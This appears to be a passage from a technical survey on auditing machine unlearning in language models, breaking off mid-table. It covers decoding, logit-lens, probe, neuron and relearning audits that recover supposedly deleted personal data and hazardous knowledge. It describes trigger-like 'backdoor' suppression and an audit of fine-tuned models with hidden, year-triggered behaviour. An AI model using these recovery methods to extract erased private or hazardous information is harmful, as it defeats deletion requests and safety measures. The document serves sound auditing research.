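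The retrained model is a control for the main worry about false positives. It received the same questions, incomplete answers and character restrictions as the unlearned models, so its error would have fallen too if any of these had supplied the missing facts. Soft tokens tuned towards a known answer fail this kind of test. Inverse decoding uses no tuning, and for all four attributes it gave lower errors on the three models unlearned by forms of gradient ascent than on the retrained model.

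The control covers inverse decoding but not the restricted greedy rule used after refusal training. This omission matters little for birth years, because a random guess from the range has an error of about 0.5, far above 0.03.

### NPO and the middle of the ranking

NPO resisted recovery better, and restricted greedy decoding barely reduced the error. NPO's updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely, so the correct character may end up in the middle of the ranking, where an auditor who picks the most or least likely character would miss it.

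For birth years, NPO's ordinary error was 0.55. This is close to the error of a random guess, so the score alone is no evidence that the model retained the information. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model had not fully lost it, because the other methods scored higher. If anything, those higher scores are further from what successful unlearning should produce.

For postcodes and insurance numbers, they tried a restricted beam search. The search keeps the $N$ most likely partial answers instead of just one, extends each with permitted characters, and again keeps the best $N$. This helps when the correct first character isn't the most likely one. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example in which sampling the first token of a sensitive answer made the model much more confident about the tokens that followed.

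Finally, the researchers compared the closest of the $N$ candidates with the true postcode, and did the same for $N$ different random postcodes. From $N = 10$ upwards, the beam search always came closer. Both methods had the same advantage, since the best candidate was chosen using the true postcode in each case. The comparison may even put the beam search at a disadvantage, because its candidates tend to share most of their characters while random postcodes are more varied. This is good evidence that NPO left some trace of the postcodes, but it does not amount to recovering them, because someone without the answer could not tell which candidate was closest. The researchers also didn't run the beam search on the retrained model, and they tested only five people's postcodes.

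Earlier audits also used lists of candidates. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer appeared anywhere in a list of limited length. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this length the attack budget. One of the lists in the 2023 paper included the tokens whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next, so a steep fall was already used as a clue to the deleted answer.

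### What "robust" means in the definition

Hu and colleagues call an unlearned model $f^u$ "α-effective β-robust" if

$$L(f^u, D_{fgt}) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad L(\mathcal{W}(f^u, \ldots), D_{fgt}) \le \beta \ \text{ for some auditing algorithm } \mathcal{W}$$

where $L$ is the average error on the forget set $D_{fgt}$. The first condition concerns ordinary replies and the second concerns what an auditor can recover. Despite the name, a smaller β means that the model is less robust. The model with the KL penalty is roughly 1.0-effective and 0.03-robust on postcodes, which is about as bad as a result can be. The researchers pay most attention to the difference, $\Delta = \alpha - \beta$, because it measures how much the audit adds to what the model already reveals.

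Taken literally, the definition requires only that a suitable algorithm exist, and there is always one that ignores the model and prints the five correct postcodes. Every model, including the retrained one, would then be 0-robust. The definition becomes useful if the auditor has to fix the algorithm without using the answers, and if β is compared with its value for a retrained model. The decoding rules in the study nearly meet the first requirement. Hu and colleagues chose between the greedy and inverse rules to suit each unlearning method, and for NPO the measured error influenced their choice. But choosing one of two rules for a whole forget set supplies at most one bit of information, which is far too little to explain the recovery of several postcodes.

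An auditor who didn't know the unlearning method could try both rules, which would still narrow an insurance number from a billion possibilities to two.

### Small forget sets and heavily memorised facts

A few exact matches are enough to prove that a model retained something, but five people are too few to estimate how often a method fails. The four wordings of each question don't add independent evidence, since they all have the same answer.

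The facts were also unusually well memorised. Each appeared in four wordings, and fine-tuning made 30 passes over the dataset, so the model was trained on each fact about 120 times. Unlearning was intensive too, with gradient ascent making 180 passes over the 20 question-and-answer pairs about postcodes. If someone's address appeared only once or twice in the pretraining data, a model may rank it quite differently, both before and after unlearning.

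The auditor's incomplete answer repeats the exact wording of the training data, which someone checking a commercial model would seldom know. Inverse decoding would also be impossible if the service showed the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens.

### Unlearning outside the weights

Hu and colleagues describe a language model as three parts, $f = (h, \pi, g)$, where $h$ prepares the prompt, $\pi$ is the network that computes the logits and $g$ is the decoding rule. Some unlearning methods change only $h$, for example by adding an instruction not to answer, and others change only $g$. Both leave the original network in place, so an auditor who holds the weights can recover the original model by restoring the ordinary prompt or decoding rule. Hu and colleagues conclude that such methods hide the information without removing it and do not satisfy the GDPR's right to erasure.

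They also list Who Is Harry Potter? among the methods that change only decoding, which seems to be a mistake. The published model is a fine-tuned Llama 2 with different weights, so restoring the decoding rule would not undo the unlearning.

An auditor limited to prompts can reach the opposite verdict about the same kind of method. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, propose EASE, which computes

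$$\ell_{EASE} = \ell_D - \beta^-\ell^- + \beta^+\ell^+$$

at each step. Here $\ell_D$ are the original model's logits. A small assistant model trained on the forget set and similar retained examples supplies $\ell^-$, and another trained on only those retained examples supplies $\ell^+$. The subtraction lowers the forgotten answers, and the addition restores nearby knowledge that should stay.

Cong and colleagues put 40 TOFU questions to several models, with two true facts about the same author in each prompt. Word overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.509 for the original model, 0.312 after NPO and 0.238 with EASE, the lowest of the five unlearning methods. Anyone who has the weights can delete EASE's two correction terms and recover the original model. They would also have a second source of the information in the assistant behind $\ell^-$, which has learned the forget set. Cong and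 colleagues state that they do not claim EASE removes information from the weights or withstands an attacker with access to them.

EASE aims to answer as a retrained model would, but the retrained model scored 0.411, so EASE's low score is not clearly a success by that standard. Differences in phrasing may explain part of the gap. Over-suppression may also contribute, and an auditor might be able to detect it in the logits even without being able to switch the correction off.

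An auditor who reads the logits can also expose methods that satisfy a text-only auditor. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of handling questions that resemble the forget set. One adds an instruction to refuse, and the other rotates the model's activations away from the forgotten subject. On TOFU's smallest forget set, the refusal instruction failed with a forget quality (TOFU's p-value) of 0.003, while the rotation passed with 0.77. An instruction can keep the answer out of the reply while leaving its probability largely intact. The rotation changes that probability, so it can pass a test based on logits. On the next larger forget set, however, it failed too, with a p-value of 0.0014. An auditor with the weights can switch off either one. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the content stays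 in the weights, and they intend the rotation for models whose weights are not public.

The approach can be reasonable when a company keeps the model on its own servers and wants to filter its answers, because outsiders can't remove the filter. Such methods also don't require fine-tuning, which is one reason researchers such as Pu, Shi and colleagues, in *Decoding-Unlearning*, continue to develop them. But these methods would be a poor answer to a deletion request and would offer little protection once someone published the weights.

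Proving deletion to the person who asked for it can create a similar problem. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that methods that don't change the weights leave a provider with no evidence of deletion in them. If an unlearned model differs too little from the original, they train it further until the average log-probability of forgotten answers has fallen by at least 6 per token, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. A digit that the original model was sure of would then have a probability of about 0.25%, compared with the 10% expected from a model without the information. Inverse decoding might then find the digit, though Tiwary and colleagues did not test this.

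They recognise that a gap large enough to prove deletion can reveal what someone asked to delete. To prevent this, they propose keeping the unlearned model private and using it as a filter. The original model drafts each reply, and the system rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. The provider therefore has to keep the original model, which still contains the deleted data.

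Even exact unlearning offers no protection against someone who also has the original model's logits. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that compares the log-probabilities of the original and retrained models. It favours tokens that are more likely under the original model and excludes any that are improbable under it. The resulting text can closely resemble the deleted data. This information comes from the original model, so an auditor who counted the result as a failure of the retrained model would report a false positive.

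## Auditors who examine activations and neurons

An answer can appear partway through a model's layers and fade before the last one. The logits may then show little sign of it, but an auditor who reads the activations can still find it.

### Twenty candidates each for a strong and a weak auditor

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal let a strong auditor and a weak one each collect 20 candidate answers to a question. The audit succeeded if the deleted answer was among them. The researchers had three situations in mind. Someone might try the candidates one by one, like passwords, or act on all of them at once, for example by harassing a person at every address on the list. And a person who has asked for their address to be deleted may not be satisfied if it still appears in a short list.

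The main test used 587 facts that the open model GPT-J could complete correctly with a one-token answer. The researchers deleted these facts with ROME, a method that edits a weight matrix in a single layer, so that the model answered "dummy" instead.

The strong auditor used the logit lens to read candidate words from earlier layers. It took either the $k$ most probable tokens from each of $|L|$ layers, giving $B = k|L|$ candidates, or the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between consecutive layers. The weak auditor had another model paraphrase the question and then sampled replies. The strong auditor found up to 38% of the deleted answers and the weak one up to 29%.

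Some of these successes could be guesses. Patil and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J had known, so they had no baseline for guessing. GPT-J got about two thirds of the facts with one-token answers wrong, and running the same audit on those would have given a rough baseline. The strong auditor's 18% success rate with a single candidate is harder to explain by luck.

They also varied what the edit trained the model to do. The table gives the share of deleted answers that each audit found with 20 candidates.

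| Aim of the edit | Strong auditor, most probable tokens | Strong auditor, largest rises and falls | Weak auditor, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the old answer improbable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Give a particular false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Make all tokens equally likely in several layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Of these edits, teaching the model a false answer looks best to the weak auditor and worst to the strong one. The last edit, which the researchers designed to defeat the logit lens, almost does so, but paraphrased questions still bring out more than a quarter of the answers. A strong auditor who relied on the activations alone would have missed them. Anyone with the weights can also prompt the model, so there is little reason not to run both audits.

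### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used public models that various methods had unlearned on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

As a model processes a token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. If neuron $i$ has the activation $a_i$, it contributes that number times a fixed vector $w_i$:

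$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Researchers can therefore study both the text that activates a neuron and the words that its vector makes more likely. To read the vector, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that relates it to words the model might produce. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely.

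Such sharing makes precise deletion difficult, because changing this neuron to remove knowledge about hacking could also affect an answer about the Bible. Facts are also spread across many neurons. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons per fact to remove 15 of the 18 facts they tested. When they disrupted the neurons used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

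Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons are a good unit of analysis. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites one study in which neurons scored lower on interpretability than features learned by a separate network, and another in which about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

### The wrong letter and the right answer

WMDP-cyber has 1,987 questions. In the usual test, the model sees four options labelled A to D and has to choose a letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then took away the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer:

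$$\hat a = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,2,3,4\}} p(a_j \mid q)$$

凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The two tests can disagree because choosing a letter requires the model to know the fact, connect the right answer with its label, and output that label. A model that responded "A" to every question about cybersecurity would score about 25% even if it had lost no knowledge. Ranking, on the other hand, doesn't measure how improbable all four answers have become. Suppose unlearning lowers the right answer's probability to one in a billion and that of each wrong answer to one in ten billion. The right answer still ranks first, even though the model will almost never write any of the four.

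A model can fail multiple-choice questions without any unlearning. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered every one correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The weights hadn't changed, so the model can't have lost the facts. In this preliminary work, the researchers traced the errors to parts of the model that normally attend to the correct option but did so less when the sentence was added.

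The amount of knowledge that "most of the questions" represents depends on how many of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose an original model answers 45% of the questions correctly and guesses whenever it lacks the answer. It then contains the answers to about 27% and guesses another 18% correctly, so about four in ten of its correct answers are luck. If removing the letters reshuffles the guesses, a model that has lost nothing would rank the right answer first on only about 69% of the questions it had answered correctly before, and a model that has lost everything would do so on 25%. On these assumptions, a score of 50% means that more than half of the knowledge survived.

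The lower figure could be too low, since a model with no special knowledge of cybersecurity may still recognise some wrong options as implausible. Answer length can also distort the ranking unless the auditor corrects for it, because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. The original model's score on the same ranking test would be a better upper figure, and the score of a comparable model pretrained without cybersecurity text would be a better lower one.

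### Two forms of suppression

The ranking shows that many of the models retained knowledge, but not why their letter scores fell. Comparing neurons before and after unlearning revealed two mechanisms behind the drop.

In the first, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger. When the model processes it, the unlearned weights disrupt the internal computation, and the model fails to produce the answer. Shone and Dunlap call this "backdoor"-like, by analogy with models secretly trained to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. The methods that look most successful on the letter test work this way. An auditor who asks only typical cybersecurity questions triggers the disruption every time, and so can't tell whether the model still has the information.

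A 2024 research note, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, had already found something similar in RMU. It reported that in hazardous contexts, RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk", which makes the output incoherent. This is consistent with RMU's training objective, which uses a random vector.

The second mechanism acts near the output. The answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Neurons that were active on all kinds of text before unlearning become many times more active. 凤凰网 lists four methods that work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method meant to withstand later fine-tuning.

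Ranking by probability can also miss knowledge, as results for two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, show. Models unlearned with these methods ranked the right answer first on 32% to 47% of questions. After the researchers cancelled the disturbance inside the models, they did so on 72% to 84%. This would not have brought back answers that unlearning had erased, so the models must have retained them.

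The study therefore does not clearly identify any method that removes knowledge. Shone and Dunlap conclude that "most" of the methods they tested appear to hide it, and 凤凰网's account names none that removed it. A low ranking may reflect stronger suppression, so the nine models that failed the ranking test have not necessarily lost the knowledge. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* offers a more promising candidate. It reports that unlearning held up better across question formats, under relearning and in tests for latent knowledge when it targeted the components involved in recalling facts, which suppression at the output leaves in place.

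### How much access to neurons helps an auditor

The same study directly compares an auditor's results with different levels of access, although the task was to find hidden behaviour, not forgotten facts. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 fine-tuned models three times each, without knowing what their training had involved. Each model hid a behaviour. The auditor identified it in 40% of the 174 audits when it had only the models' outputs, in 61% when it could also amplify the direction in which fine-tuning had changed a model most, and in 75% when it had readings from the neurons as well.

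One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in a reply, but the auditor with neuron readings found it all three times.

These percentages cover only models that contained something for auditors to find, so they reflect misses but not false alarms on the ten clean models, which would have to be counted separately. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of each model's training. The neuron readings require the original model for comparison, which outsiders auditing a commercial model would usually lack.

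### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Many audits of activations use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. *Suppression is not Deletion*, for example, uses one. As with soft tokens tuned towards a known answer, the information in a probe's predictions may come from its training and not from the model.

Hu and colleagues used 400 invented people with eight blood types among them. A model might know nobody's blood type but still have different activations for each name. If each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe, the simplest common kind, can fit any labels for up to 4,097 vectors, provided that they are in general position (roughly, none can be built from the others). The probe could therefore learn all 400 people's blood types perfectly from a model that contains none of them. Rewording the questions might not expose the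 error, because the names would still identify the people.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes that predict grammatical properties. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appears. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. There is no grammar in them to discover, so the probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

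$$\text{selectivity} = Acc_{\text{real}} - Acc_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 93% on random ones has low selectivity and provides little evidence about the model. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks on nouns and verbs, and more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that low selectivity doesn't show that the information is absent.

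*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check because the random labels make the task unnaturally simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it has the same label everywhere, so a probe that only memorises does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests suggested that the method learned little. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations contribute nothing to the control task, because if they identify the word, they already supply half of what the probe needs.

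Later researchers have adapted the control to test for the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes were using only a state's position in a chain of reasoning by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels. An auditor of Hu and colleagues' data could likewise shuffle the blood types among people called Taylor to test whether a probe was using first names.

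In a cleaner design for unlearning, the auditor trains the probe on people whose blood types the model is supposed to keep, then tests it on the 20 people the model was supposed to forget. The probe wasn't trained on their blood types, so it can't have memorised them, and chance would give two or three correct answers. A high score would mean that the unlearned model still encodes the facts, provided that a retrained model scores near chance under the same procedure.

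Shone and Dunlap's main result does not need a control task, because neither ranking four answers by probability nor comparing a neuron with its earlier state involves training a classifier that could itself learn the answers.

Their interventions carry a different risk, since the original model holds all of the knowledge and anything copied from it might bring answers along. In several models, the researchers returned a tiny share of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their original state, and some suppressed answers ranked first again. So small a change is unlikely to have supplied answers to many unrelated questions, because a single fact usually involved dozens or hundreds of neurons in the companion study. The change probably removed an obstacle to knowledge that was still there.

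The suitable control for an intervention is a random one of the same size. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) made this comparison. An intervention derived from the difference between activations before and after unlearning restored part of the forgotten material, while random noise restored much less. The researchers estimated the intervention only from English text, yet it also worked in other languages, which makes it less likely that it simply contained the English answers.

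### Decodable and usable information

Information is decodable if an outside classifier can predict it from a model's activations, and usable if the model itself can draw on it to produce an answer. A probe tests only whether information is decodable. The activations for Taylor Zimmerman might contain a trace of N5J2E7 that no later layer responds to, so a probe could recover the postcode even though the model could not use it to answer. To show that information is usable, an auditor has to change the activations that carry it and see whether the answers change.

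*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested these properties separately on neurons that supposedly cause models to make things up. A probe could predict false answers from a small set of neurons, and suppressing those neurons changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the probe had selected only some of the neurons involved, a few from each of several larger groups whose activity rises and falls together. An auditor who switched off only the neurons selected by a probe could therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the model did not use the information.

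The logit lens lies between a probe and an intervention. It uses the model's own output layer and needs no training, so it can't memorise an answer. When Patil and colleagues taught GPT-J false answers, the lens still listed the old answer in over 99% of cases. But the edited model gave the false answers, so finding an old answer in the list doesn't show that the model would use it on any other question.

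Which standard matters depends on why someone wanted the information removed. By Deeb and Roger's definition, removal has failed if a postcode can still be decoded. For hazardous knowledge, it matters more whether the model can use the knowledge to help someone. A trace that only a trained classifier can read may be of little help today, but auditors can't tell from the activations how much further training the model would need to use that trace again.

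## Auditors who may retrain the model

An auditor who has the weights can train an unlearned model further and see whether the forgotten information comes back. Such a relearning audit can reveal information that doesn't show in replies, logits or activations. But training can also teach a model new information, so if the auditor's training data contains the answer, a correct reply afterwards is no evidence that the model had retained it.

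### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid most of this problem by splitting the forget set into two parts. One part, $T$, might include the year Pac-Man was released (1980), and the other, $V$, the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975). They make the model unlearn both parts, fine-tune it on $T$ alone, and test it on $V$. Pac-Man's release date gives no clue to when Juan Carlos became king, so if the model now gives the right year, the fine-tuning can't have supplied it.

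Fine-tuning on $T$ can still help, because the unlearning treated both parts alike. An unlearning method may leave the dates in the weights and teach the model a general habit of not giving them. Training on $T$ removes this habit, so the model gives the dates in $V$ too. If the method has erased the dates, training on $T$ cannot recover those in $V$. Deeb and Roger call the procedure "retraining on T", which is unrelated to the retrained model used as a control in other audits.

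They built four datasets, each with five groups of 157 four-option questions. Four groups (628 questions) form $T$ and the fifth is $V$.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | A general test of many school and university subjects, regrouped so that the groups share little information | Pretraining |
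| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates and tests of skill | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

The main tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on statements of the wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They then fine-tuned on $T$ at six learning rates, for six passes each, and kept the best score on $V$.

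### What the 88% measures

The main result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For facts from pretraining, the rate was above 88% with all three methods. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the rate is relative to the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. That is the better comparison, because 628 practice questions can also make the original model better at multiple-choice tests.

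The recovery rate counts correct guesses as retained knowledge, though. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model 61.6%, so the rate is 88%. If we subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the rate falls to 81%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge survived.

Stronger unlearning made little difference. Fine-tuning on $T$ restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

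For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Guessing could account for nearly all of that, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays. If the original model answers almost every question correctly, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of about 25%, and keeping the best of 36 scores raises it further. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make fine-tuned facts easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

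### A model that never knew, and one that certainly did

To check that $T$ contains no clues to $V$, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never learned any of the random birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2% (49 of 157 correct). Guessing would produce roughly the same result, since the best of 36 scores will usually be a few points above 25% by luck. Learning the question format therefore can't explain the high recovery after RMU.

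The three datasets from pretraining have no such control, so the argument for them depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to guarantee. A model that has lost the date of Juan Carlos's accession may still retain the facts that Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him. It could then reconstruct the date from these facts, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that unlearning had only hidden it.

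The researchers also tested a model that certainly retained the information. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but was 82% on other people's, which means the model was suppressing the information person by person. Fine-tuning on $T$ raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The audit can therefore recover fine-tuned facts, which makes the low recovery rates in the main test more convincing.

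An earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion about the birthdays. Its dataset accidentally listed a few names more than once with different birth years, and the audit seemed to recover the forgotten information. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates. Once every name was unique, most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared.

### Relearning from related text

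Someone trying to recover forgotten information may have none of the forget set, but they can usually find text on the same subject. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether retraining on such text is enough to recover the information. They criticise earlier relearning audits whose training text could answer the test questions directly. One audit retrained the model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it who Harry's friends were.

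In their TOFU test, the researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn ten authors. They picked one book by each author and removed every mention of it from the text used for relearning. Asked for famous books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only another of his books, it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*. The model recovered the missing titles in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning. Success also fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, so an auditor who tests only the final model could miss information that surfaced earlier.

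A similar test retrained an unlearned Llama 2 on Harry Potter text, leaving out the sentences that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model then produced the name Hermione Granger. This is good evidence that the model still held the name, but weaker evidence that the unlearned text had left a trace. Llama 2 had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, before the researchers fine-tuned it on the passages they later made it unlearn. A model without that fine-tuning would probably know the name too.

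Hu, Fu and colleagues tested relearning on WMDP by fine-tuning models on general public information that did not answer the test questions. A language model then rated replies to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. In one set of tests, the original model scored 5.92. Models unlearned by three methods scored between 1.00 and 1.67, then between 5.08 and 5.20 after relearning. The unlearned models often wrote broken text, so some of the rise may reflect better writing. A recovered book title is stronger evidence, because fluency alone can't produce it.

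Researchers used lists of names to study why relearning works. They trained a model on lists in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on the lists only as far as "Anthony". After 17 steps of fine-tuning, "Mark" came back in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original training data, but never if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made each name improbable without breaking the link between them, so restoring the first name helped to restore the second.

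The text used for relearning also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 100% of tests, lists of women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. The rate without relearning was zero, but the 9% should be compared with the rate for a model that had never seen the pair, which would probably write "Mark" now and then when continuing a list of common men's names.

### Sentence form and subject matter

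BLUR, a later benchmark by several of the same researchers, concluded that relearning works better the closer the training text is to the forgotten subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained for one pass over each collection of text, and the collections differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave each model the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter model, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

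Yoon and colleagues attribute relearning mainly to the form of the sentences used for retraining. They made a model forget authors from the TOFU dataset, then tested whether it could give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. They retrained the model either on other questions about the same authors or on questions about different authors that had the same form as the test questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, while retraining on the same question form restored them within a few updates.

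New information can't explain the difference between the two results, because the collection that failed contained the answers and the one that succeeded contained none of the forgotten names. For example, one test answer is the name of the author born in Kuwait City, and the collection that failed included that name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, in a question about where he was born.

Unlearning had raised the loss more on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names. Training on similar sentences restored the phrases, and the model could then produce the names again. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, the loss rose more evenly, and after 50 steps of unlearning the same relearning audit recovered no names. An auditor who knows how the developers worded the forget set therefore has an advantage over one who knows only its subject.

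### When training adds the answer

Fine-tuning on the whole forget set carries the clearest risk of a false positive. *BLADE* (2026) does this for one pass over TOFU and reports that both its own unlearning method and a rival do worse afterwards. But even a retrained model would start to learn about the authors in TOFU from this training, just as soft tokens can make a model output a random string. The audit becomes informative if the retrained model is fine-tuned in the same way. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison. Its unlearned model regained the answers more slowly than models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training, but the retrained model was slower still.

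*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) trains a model on a random tenth of the forget set and measures how easily it completes an answer from a short beginning. The retrained model's score stayed low throughout. The score for a version of NPO stayed close to that, so the audit found little sign of retained answers.

Feng and colleagues' advice to add as little information as possible also applies to fine-tuning. Keeping the answers out of the training data may not be enough. When they trained a small model on some of TOFU's fictitious authors, its answers about others it had never encountered also improved. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge. Auditors therefore need to test each dataset on a model that never learned it. The random birthdays passed this kind of test, so training on some facts and testing on others can work.

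The amount of training data also matters. Feng and colleagues cite a test by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Those five examples could have undone whatever prevented the model from choosing the right letter, but they couldn't have contained the answers to the roughly 400 additional questions it got right.

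Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions with NPO and another that had unlearned longer texts with RMU, then fine-tuned each on retained material in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when it used the same format as the unlearning. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they took the model's most probable letter as its answer, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text, particularly after NPO. Hu, Fu and colleagues had likewise found that a model unlearned with RMU readily regained its multiple-choice score but not its ability to complete sentences.

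Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results in several formats. If only the letter score recovers, the auditor may have repaired the model's ability to take the test. That result doesn't prove the knowledge was gone, but it would be premature to claim full recovery.

### Models that never learned the material

Someone who trains a model from scratch can leave a subject out of its pretraining data and then run a relearning audit on the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They filtered out documents related to the biology in WMDP, and their stricter filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

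Their most useful comparison for auditors involved fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models didn't improve. If the articles had supplied the answers, the filtered models should have improved too, so the circuit-broken models must have retained the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on text about the unwanted subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Because the new text contains much of what the filter removed, this audit measures how fast a model learns the subject.

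The study also found that scores on WMDP can rise without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The researchers therefore used one subset of questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and another for which they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. In a separate experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the scores often rose. False statements can't have taught the models the correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

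Training on Deeb and Roger's 628 practice questions could have taught the model a similar trick on WMDP. Their Years dataset is less prone to this problem because the options for each event are four years, all equally long. The Years results are therefore better evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge from pretraining in place.

### Relearning speed as a measure

If unlearning has only hidden a subject in a model, the model should relearn it faster than one that never learned it. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps relearning should take when the information is gone. Models trained on data that excludes the subject can provide one. The table shows how much text on the subject each model needed to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. The figures come from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and from Glarou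 and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*.

| Study | Model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
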